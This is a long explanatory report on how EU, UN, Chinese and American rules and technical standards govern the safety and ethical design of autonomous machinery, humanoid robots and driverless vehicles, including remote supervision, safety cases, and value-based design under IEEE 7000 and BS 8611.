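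The ergonomics section of Annex III also requires an autonomous machine, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and to tell operators "what it is going to do and why". The definition of an operator includes people who install, clean or repair the machine, but not passing visitors, who know least about what it might do next.

### The remote supervisor

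The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent attention. Where relevant, it must have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor cannot approve a doubtful action, whereas a car's remote assistant can tell it to drive over an empty bag.

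The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. It must also carry out its safety functions on its own, even while following a remote order, so a premature "start" command should not make it hit someone.

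These rules make it harder to turn the supervisor into a moral crumple zone, a scapegoat for the system's failures. The general ergonomic requirements also help, since designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". But section 3.2.4 does not limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a minimum warning time for alerts. A supervisor who has every listed function could still be unable to prevent a collision if they are overseeing forty trucks and get two seconds' notice.

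The section is also badly drafted. The supervisor may act only when they can see, in person or through cameras, where the machine is moving and working, and only while its protective devices are functioning. Taken literally, this applies to stopping the machine as well as starting it, so a supervisor whose camera feed fails would not be allowed to stop the machine when they might most need to. The sensible solution is for the machine to stop itself when the connection fails. Annex III requires that the loss of a connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, but it leaves the method to the designer.

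### Who checks a learning safety component

Most manufacturers of machinery may assess their own products, but the European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. Two of these concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with such systems built in. For machinery with a built-in learning system, the outside body has to examine only that system.

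The European Union does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the compulsory outside assessment applies to a camera system whose software is trained to recognise people and then frozen before sale. On a narrow reading it does not apply, because the system's behaviour no longer evolves, but a broad reading would count the training as evolution. Under the narrow reading, the system would probably belong to another category, protective devices that detect people, whose manufacturers may do their own assessment if they follow specific official standards covering all the relevant requirements.

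A neural network that no longer learns is easier to test than one that does, but either can fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet. The argument for outside review is that a network's errors are hard to predict, and they remain so after training stops.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their designers to make effective human oversight possible, which includes giving a person the means to override or stop the system. The Act was going to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of product laws to which most of the Act's articles, including Article 14, do not apply.

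The European Commission must now use delegated acts to add replacement requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Delegated acts are rules the Commission writes under a power granted by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, either of which can object. The new requirements must reflect the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents among the matters the new requirements must cover.

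The argument for the change is that it spares manufacturers duplicate work. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a company might have needed one assessment for a collision-avoidance system under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. A single set of rules could also suit machinery better, since the AI Act has to cover software for choosing job applicants as well as software that stops a saw.

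In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves a gap in protection. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Confederation also argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment supports this argument by citing three provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality procedures.

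The claim of a gap is harder to assess. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery were originally due to apply in August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them by a year. Article 14 had therefore not yet applied to machinery, so the transfer removed no protection that workers already had. Workers did lose a guarantee, because if machinery had stayed under the Act, Article 14 would have applied on the due date whatever the Commission did. Now, if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules, no other requirement takes effect instead.

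In the meantime, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their products meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The Confederation replies that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. It is right, and the late arrival of those standards was one reason for postponing the AI Act's rules. But it goes too far in suggesting that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent cybersecurity requirement, because Annex III already requires protection against foreseeable malicious attacks. The objection holds for the quality of training data, which probably matters more for the forklift's brake.

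The unions also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a "safety component" further, since the high-risk rules cover only AI with a safety role in products that need outside assessment. The 2026 amendment excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. An emergency brake would still qualify even if its manufacturer called it "driver assistance", because it is meant to prevent injury and its failure endangers people. The requirement for outside assessment is the more immediate weakness, because if "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning, a braking system whose AI no longer learns might escape both that assessment and the replacement AI rules.

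### Standards for different kinds of robot

Legal phrases such as "safe state" do not give engineers enough detail to design a machine, so they turn to technical standards, which are voluntary. European standards bodies write or adopt some of these, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. Once the European Union has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The committees that write standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

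ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots. Its current first part (ISO, 2025) does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025. It treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because an arm without a tool or a job has few of the hazards it will have later. The installer adds a tool, such as a gripper or a blade, and must assess the hazards of the combination. According to aiplusinfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, a less authoritative guide, the 2025 edition also brings the rules for robots working alongside people into its main text.

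ISO excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach from this standard. Many of these are covered by ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and originally dealt with personal care robots. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. ISO also has a working draft of a standard for other mobile robots in industry and is preparing another for robots that balance.

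The applicable standard depends on where a robot works as well as what it can do. A humanoid that carries boxes in a closed factory during the week and greets families at an open day on Saturday would fall under a different standard on Saturday, even with the same hardware and software. Its designer has to decide which of these uses to allow, and the stricter assumption is that children will be standing next to it.

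### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

IEEE 7009, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In a traditional fail-safe design, the machine enters a safe state when something stops working. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor can have spring-loaded brakes that lock its joints when it loses power. A standing humanoid has no such state, because it stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, defines them as robots that need active control to remain balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and some wheeled robots.

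In the simplest model, a standing robot is a stick balanced on its end. Once it starts to tip, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*h*/*g*) seconds, where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at 0.9 metres, this is 0.3 seconds, so a lean of one degree becomes about 20 degrees in 0.9 seconds, which leaves a bystander little time to move. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall fell flat, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple instead, but its weight would still come down on anyone beside it.

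Locking the joints is not enough to stop a walking robot. In the same kind of model, the robot can stop without another step only if the point *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*) lies within the area its feet cover, where *x* is the position of its centre of mass and *v* is its forward speed. At 1 metre per second, that point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, usually beyond the robot's toes, so the robot has to take another step to stop.

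The European Union's Machinery Regulation is hard to apply to robots that balance actively. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. Read strictly, these requirements would rule out every such robot. However, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. The stopping rules are easier to meet. A machine must normally cut power to its motors once it has stopped, but a manufacturer may keep the power on for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop may also trigger "certain safeguard movements", which could include kneeling.

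A safe stop for a humanoid is therefore a short manoeuvre, like a driverless car leaving its lane before it halts. The robot has to stop whatever its arms are doing, keep its legs powered, take any step it needs, and lower itself into a position it can hold without power before it switches off its motors. This requires reserve energy, and sensors to check that nobody is where the robot is about to kneel. Stopping the arms can also be complicated. If the robot has trapped a worker's hand, it must release its grip without losing its balance, and if it is carrying a patient, it must not let go.

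None of this helps if a knee motor or the balance computer has failed. Designers can duplicate some parts, but the main protection against the remaining failures is to keep people at least as far away as the robot is tall. That may be possible in a factory, but not when a robot is helping someone out of bed. The designer of such a robot may have to use a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power instead of legs.

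Work on a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance is at an early stage. British comments on the proposal closed in April 2025, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, and work on the European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. By the middle of 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft out for consultation. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, is still to come. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, including control methods for hardware failures and falls, so the standards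 committees have research to draw on.

### An ethical design standard in China

China may be the first country to make "ethical design requirements" for humanoid robots compulsory under that name. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was seeking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on a plan to draft such a standard (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. All nine are proposals and do not yet bind manufacturers.

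The plan addresses harms that the European rules for machinery barely cover. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and its makers could not design it to induce emotional dependence. The plan's privacy rules include automatic protection in private settings and irreversible destruction of the data in scrapped robots. Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, to help investigators establish which machine did what.

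These requirements are part of a larger programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from August that sets a 2028 target for the standards and includes assessments of social impact. It also reports that Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. A compulsory Chinese standard could therefore affect the design of robots sold elsewhere.

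Some of the proposed duties would be easy to check. For example, an inspector can press the button and see whether the emotional mode turns off. The plan also calls for limits on "excessive" emotional companionship, which the drafters will have to define. An inspector could count the hours a lonely person spends talking to a robot, but the count alone would not show whether the robot had made that person dependent on it or whether the person simply enjoyed talking to it.

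## What law and technical standards require of vehicles without a driver

The law on approving cars is separate from the rules for machinery, and the large markets long took different approaches to self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has matching technical requirements in a form that also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

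The June vote did not make either text binding. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Each party should now start its own process for putting the text into national law, and any party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle regulator. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the text as law, according to its *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

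In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the underlying agreement that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027, except for countries that had objected or given notice that they would not apply it from that date. UN News reported in June, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, that the rules would take effect in about a month, which does not fit this procedure.

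### The competent and careful driver

The central requirement in the UNECE's draft global regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The system must also obey traffic rules, must not cause a collision, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

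The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, supported adoption but told NHTSA that the comparison with a human driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". The text does not define the driver or explain how a company would show that its system is as good as that driver.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 33 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after 30 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs 37 metres, and hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. Both reaction times sound reasonable for a careful driver, but an automated car that hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h has done worse than the first driver and better than the second.

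The calculation also leaves out most of what makes a driver careful. A careful driver who sees parked vans beside a school slows down before anybody steps out. At 30 km/h, even the driver who reacts more slowly stops within about 18 metres. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the mathematical driver models engineers use for such comparisons, says that a reference driver should identify a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response. If a company compares only emergency braking, its car could pass even if it drives past the vans too fast.

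Regulators deliberately chose a broad goal. In a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports on vehicles in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A fixed list of tests cannot cover every situation on a public road, and a company can tune its software to tests it knows in advance. A test that suits a lorry on a motorway may also be useless for a shuttle in a town centre.

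Fixed tests also have a measurement problem. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, uses models of human drivers to set benchmarks in three types of traffic scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) varied how testers describe those scenarios in numbers, and found that the effect of this choice depended on the scenario, the driver model and the criteria for judging performance. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide what a careful driver would do, whether the rule sets a goal or a fixed test.

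The Alliance still has a point about who makes that decision. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes that a comparison with a careful driver could refer to "any chosen performance metric", including crash statistics, traffic violations or changes in traffic flow. A company that can choose the metric might pick the one on which its car scores best. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and that no single approach is presumed better. A manufacturer could compare its car with a model driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both.

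An explanation is more credible if the company commits to a measure before seeing the results. Under a goal-based rule, an authority could ask for this commitment and add a few fixed tests as a minimum. The guidance only interprets the rules, so it cannot make this compulsory, and the UN forum will not vote on the guidance before March 2027.

### A safety case for yielding to pedestrians

Under the UN texts, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through the vehicles' use on the road. Independent auditors inside and outside the company must check it periodically. They examine the organisation rather than the car, so they might ask how a near-miss report reaches the engineers and who has the authority to stop a software release.

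The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that, within its operational design domain, its car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings at least as well as a competent and careful driver. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
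|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian in time | Its detection range exceeds its stopping distance | Track measurements by day, at night and in rain | Few tests with small children, wheelchair users or people behind vans |
| It recognises that the person may cross | It yields whenever it is unsure | Recorded crossings, replayed in simulation | Simulated people may hesitate less than real ones |
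| It still stops if a part fails | A second brake circuit takes over | Tests in which engineers disable parts | One cause may disable both circuits |
| It keeps yielding in service | The company finds and corrects failures | Near-miss reports and records of software changes | Someone who jumps back may never complain |

The last column matters most because the company uses it to decide what to do next. If the doubt about people behind vans is serious, engineers can run more tests, add a sensor, lower the car's speed on streets with parked vehicles, or remove those streets from the domain.

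Testing alone will not remove doubts about whether a driverless car reliably yields to pedestrians. Suppose a company stages 3,000 crossings and the car yields every time. If the trials are independent and resemble real crossings, the company can be 95% confident that the car fails less than about once in 1,000 crossings, because a car with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of yielding every time. But a fleet that meets pedestrians at 10,000 crossings a day could still fail about ten times a day at that rate. Most of those failures would frighten people rather than injure them. To support a stronger claim, the company needs many more trials, good reasons to think the design prevents failures, and reports of how the cars behave on public roads.

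A safety case is easy to write badly because the company picks the claims and supplies the evidence, and its staff have reason to stop looking for doubts once the document seems complete. Sidley notes that the draft UN rules let authorities ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. However, in October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its own requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

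*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that companies can no longer show that a vehicle is safe just by collecting the documents each standard asks for, and proposes developing the safety argument alongside the vehicle. Engineers can then discover the problem with parked vans while they can still move a sensor, rather than a week before launch, when they will be tempted to explain it away.

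Newer software makes the argument harder to write. Some driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. For these systems, the first two rows of the table would describe one network, and engineers could not test detection and recognition separately. Japan told the UN drafting group in October that such systems may handle varied traffic well, but that their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which complicates accident investigations. Other systems accept instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, and argues that the instructions create new hazards. A passenger in a hurry might tell the car to keep going while someone is on the crossing.

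### Faults, harm without a fault, and the whole argument

Three technical standards help companies prepare a safety case. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the design was inadequate for the situation or someone misused the car in a foreseeable way. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, is for checking whether the safety case's argument covers everything relevant and whether the evidence supports it. It sets no pass mark for the car's driving.

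When a robotaxi fails to stop at dusk for a woman carrying a large umbrella, the relevant standard depends on the cause. If a damaged chip corrupted the camera image, the company should review its work under ISO 26262. If every part worked but the software had been trained on too few examples of umbrellas, the problem falls under ISO 21448. If the lens was dirty because the depot had stopped cleaning it every day, and nobody had considered how the cleaning schedule affected detection, an assessor using UL 4600 should have asked why the safety case did not cover the depot.

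Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the two ISO standards as the accepted way to show that a vehicle meets the current state of the art. They also found that both standards cover a failing vehicle only until it stops, so a company can comply and still have no good plan for a car stuck on a hard shoulder.

### Stopping, and starting again

When a vehicle can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which recent UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition". The new name is probably more accurate. Kröger and Brettin stress that the condition is only the least risky one available at that moment and may not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might need to stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who violently interfere with the driving.

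Stopping can endanger people behind the vehicle. In May 2026 the drafters proposed a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in the fallback entries of an annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop. This gives other drivers more time to react than an emergency stop would, but the failing car must still be able to steer, brake and sense its surroundings throughout.

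Restarting after a stop has received much less attention. Under European rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found nothing on what to do if the cause remains, or on partial failures. For example, a car that has lost its backup power supply can still drive, but one more fault could disable it. Someone has to decide whether it is safer for the car to stay on the shoulder or drive slowly to the next exit.

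In Germany, a person called the technical supervisor helps decide how a stationary car should proceed. The supervisor does not normally steer. The car proposes one or more manoeuvres, and the supervisor approves one. If the car asks for an alternative, the supervisor must suggest one, which the driving system then checks. The supervisor can also deactivate the system. This role is broader than that of the remote supervisor under the Machinery Regulation. In Switzerland, if the car cannot leave its stopping place by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move it. German law also restricts how a car may choose between victims when a crash is unavoidable.

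The German arrangement usefully has the person and the car check each other, but it may also give the person an impossible job. A supervisor may have several vehicles to watch, nothing to do for hours, and then a sudden emergency on an unfamiliar road with poor video. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes "rather likely", though they expect fewer as supervisors gain experience. They worked through possible scenarios, a method that can identify such difficulties but cannot measure how often they occur. A careful designer would assume that the supervisor will sometimes be late or wrong, and would make it as safe as possible for the car to wait. The United Kingdom has suggested that the UN rules may need requirements for when a car expects remote support and does not get it.

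Cars that still have a driver's seat raise a related problem when the user does not respond to a takeover request in time. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the UN rules to say clearly that the car must then stop by itself. They would also replace a check for hands on the wheel with evidence that the person is looking at the road, can reach the controls and has responded properly. Their proposal is better for other road users than British law, which makes a sleeping user responsible again without any benefit to them.

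### Records and reports from the road

Vehicles must store tamper-protected data on the automated system's performance in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a June 2026 amendment made it compulsory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in the first seven seconds. The images should show whether a pedestrian was visible, but not an earlier decision to take a street outside the car's domain. The United Kingdom has also noted that the rules, through an oversight, do not require a record of remote termination, in which someone at a distance disables the automated driving features.

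Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report serious events to the authorities. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft thresholds would require reports of trivial cases. For example, someone who goes to a pharmacy for a plaster might count as having received medical attention, and a car might need towing because of one broken sensor. These complaints about the wording are fair, but a higher threshold could leave minor collisions unreported, and a run of them may be the first sign of a defect that later kills someone.

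The European Commission has therefore suggested monitoring near misses as well. It presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These measures may work less well for automated cars, which make different mistakes from the human drivers in the study. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. One bad update could stop a thousand taxis in the same minute, which cannot happen with human drivers.

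### Valet parking as a detailed specification

The European Union's rules for automated valet parking show what regulators can specify when a vehicle's task is narrow. A driver leaves the car at the entrance of a car park, and the car finds a space and later returns. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dated 3 March, lets manufacturers sell such cars in unlimited numbers. An earlier scheme for fully automated vehicles allowed only 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

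The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit if the car park is narrow. The car must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle that crosses or stands in its path. This strict rule is realistic because a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres from 30 km/h, compared with 75 metres from motorway speed. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. They also cover a sensor, cut the wireless connection, and use objects that are hard for the sensors to detect, such as ones that barely contrast with the background.

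Testers must try to override the system from outside the moving car and from inside. After the outside override, the car must reach a minimal risk condition. When the tester inside uses the driving controls, the car must follow "the declared strategy of the manufacturer". The manufacturer therefore decides whether a child who grabs the steering wheel stops the car, takes control of it or has no effect, but must declare this choice in advance and show that the car follows it. If the manufacturer does not allow occupants, the system must work only when no person or animal is inside.

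The specification sets no minimum size for the "smallest relevant object" used in several tests. It defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand further scenarios, so it could refuse such a system, but setting the minimum at the size of a small child would have been safer.

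The manufacturer is solely responsible for compliance with these technical rules, even if a garage owner runs the cameras and radio links that guide the car. This prevents the two companies from blaming each other when the connection fails. Other parties can still owe compensation. For example, a garage owner who knowingly leaves a broken camera in place may be liable to someone the car injures. The operating manual must also define every role needed for safe operation and document who holds it, which is close to the philosophers' tracing condition.

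### China's standard and America's missing steering wheels

China is adding detail to the UN rules and making the result compulsory. According to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), its industry ministry had finished drafting a national standard by late June 2026, and the draft was going through approval. The standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation and adds standard test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it has more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems than the UN text, and stronger duties to train and inform users so that they do not misuse the system or trust it too much. The standard will be a useful comparison for the argument about goals and tests, since cars built to a similar general framework will also have to pass fixed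 scenarios.

The United States has no federal regulation of this kind for automated driving. Existing federal safety standards, written with human drivers in mind, still apply, and a company needs an exemption for a vehicle that does not meet one of them. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, obtained a two-year exemption in the summer of 2026 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that Tesla put its Cybercab, which also lacks them, into service in Austin without going through that process, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. Bode is a harsh critic of Tesla, but he quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who called the company's decision to ignore the process "gobsmacking". The investigation alone does not establish that the Cybercab breaks a standard.

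A steering wheel may not make a robotaxi safer. A passenger may be drunk, blind or a child, and anyone who grabs the wheel at speed could cause the crash that a manual override is meant to prevent. Manual controls do help, however, once the car has stopped. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes draft UN guidance on obeying the police, which mentions letting an officer drive the vehicle as one option. If the car has no wheel, the company needs another way to move it out of a fire engine's path, and must make sure that method works when the car's own software has failed.

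The exemption process matters because it requires a company to explain such substitutes to the regulator before the public rides in the vehicle, but it is slow and awkward if every new design needs an exemption. The UN forum dealt with this problem by amending about 90 regulations so that they also apply to vehicles without driver controls. NHTSA has studied how 81 American standards could apply to automated vehicles, and regulators are considering whether to drop the steering-wheel requirements for fully driverless ones, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). The agency is also updating its guidance on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and is accepting public comments until 31 July 2027. That guidance will be voluntary, so an American company whose car meets the older standards can still choose not to write a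 safety case.

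## Design processes that turn values into requirements, and the case studies of their use

A safety case can show only that a machine meets the requirements its designers wrote down. Engineers know how to write a requirement for stopping distance, but writing one for privacy or dignity is harder. Ethics by design is the practice of turning such values into stated, testable requirements during development. Several voluntary standards describe how to do this.

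### Origins

Value sensitive design, the main forerunner of these standards, dates from the 1990s. Its practitioners work out what a value such as privacy means for a particular product, study the people the product will affect, and examine which technical features support or harm the value. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, credit it with over 200 case studies but criticize it for giving companies no strict sequence of steps.

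In 2010 a group brought together by the EPSRC, Britain's public funder of engineering research, drew up a set of principles for robotics. The fourth, which Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *IEEE P7001*, is that robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and that their "machine nature should be transparent". The engineers' institute IEEE followed with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations whose first edition came out in 2019, and a series of standards. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Designers still have to work out what to build to satisfy principles like these.

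### IEEE 7000 step by step

IEEE 7000 sets out a process that organisations of any size can use to turn values into a design. IEEE published it in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021), and ISO adopted it as an international standard (ISO, 2022). Much of the published evidence about it comes from insiders such as Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who was vice-chair of the group that wrote it.

The team first describes where people will use the system, what data it needs and which other companies' services it relies on. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, tried this with a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. The start-up planned to store health records with an outside cloud company. A leak there would harm patients even if the start-up protected its own computers well, so the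 start-up needed a cloud company that would let it inspect how the records were handled.

Next, the team gathers the people affected, including those who will never use the product. The start-up listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, among them students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam and young doctors who had no ratings yet. For a robotaxi, the list would include cyclists and the depot's neighbours.

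The team and these stakeholders then answer three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

- What would be the good and bad effects if many people used the system?
- What would it do to people's character in the long run?
- Which of their own principles does it affect that they want society to keep?

A team can add a fourth question from the philosophy or religion of the place where people will use the system.

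Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe students in Vienna who studied a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main issue. Students who had read no list but had visited the shop and talked to customers found that customers cared most about getting help quickly. Because only the second group visited the shop, the visit may explain the difference better than the list does.

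The team groups the answers under a few core values and fills gaps from law and philosophy, because stakeholders rarely think of everything. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups by seven criteria. For example, the organisation must not use people merely as a means, its leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the ranking, and it must consider existing ethical guidelines. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, considering those guidelines in the fashion shop would probably move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least near the top.

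The team writes ethical value requirements for each value. For example, privacy might lead to informed consent, which in turn requires that users can find the information at once and that a layperson can understand it. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. A button that calls a shop assistant, for instance, is useless unless the shop employs enough assistants. The team then identifies threats that could stop the system from meeting each requirement and adds a technical control against each one. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and records the risk that remains. A numbered "value register" links each value to its requirements, threats and controls, so a tester can trace a feature back to the reason for it.

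### Deception and over-reliance as hazards

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, starts by identifying what could go wrong. It first appeared in 2016, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, has since revised its table of hazards. The guide defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. Deception, loss of dignity and over-reliance can all do this, so designers assess them much as they would assess the risk of a robot arm crushing someone, by estimating how often people will be exposed and how severe the harm could be.

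*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade-press account, describes a familiar order of remedies in which designers should first look for an "inherently ethical design" and use safeguards only where that is not practicable. As a general principle, a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a person doing the same job. That comparison is useful for a robot that washes patients, since nurses can also be rough or careless of someone's dignity. It is less useful for deception, because a nurse who seems fond of a patient may really be fond of them.

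*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks, crawls and lets parents watch their child through its eyes. To keep the child from believing that the bear has feelings, its software would avoid phrases such as "I like you". To discourage obsessive play, the bear would sometimes need to sleep. Winfield and Winkle found no adequate safeguard against parents relying on the bear to mind their child, so they recommended eliminating the risk by removing the parents' view through its eyes.

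They rated each risk high, medium or low by judgement, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of hazards such as over-trust. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same bear differently.

A team can also miss a hazard. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from chemical and other safety engineering in which a group applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite" to each function of a machine. They tried it in a workshop on Ari, a humanoid robot that would offer to set up a video call when its user looked lonely. For "more", they imagined Ari misreading the user's mood and the user then starting to doubt their own feelings. The workshop produced 21 entries, with several hazards repeated. Two of the hazards were missing from the 2023 edition of BS 8611. The only participants were the paper's five authors, so the workshop shows that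 the guide words help experts think of hazards, but it doesn't show which hazards would worry a patient.

### Transparency that an inspector can check

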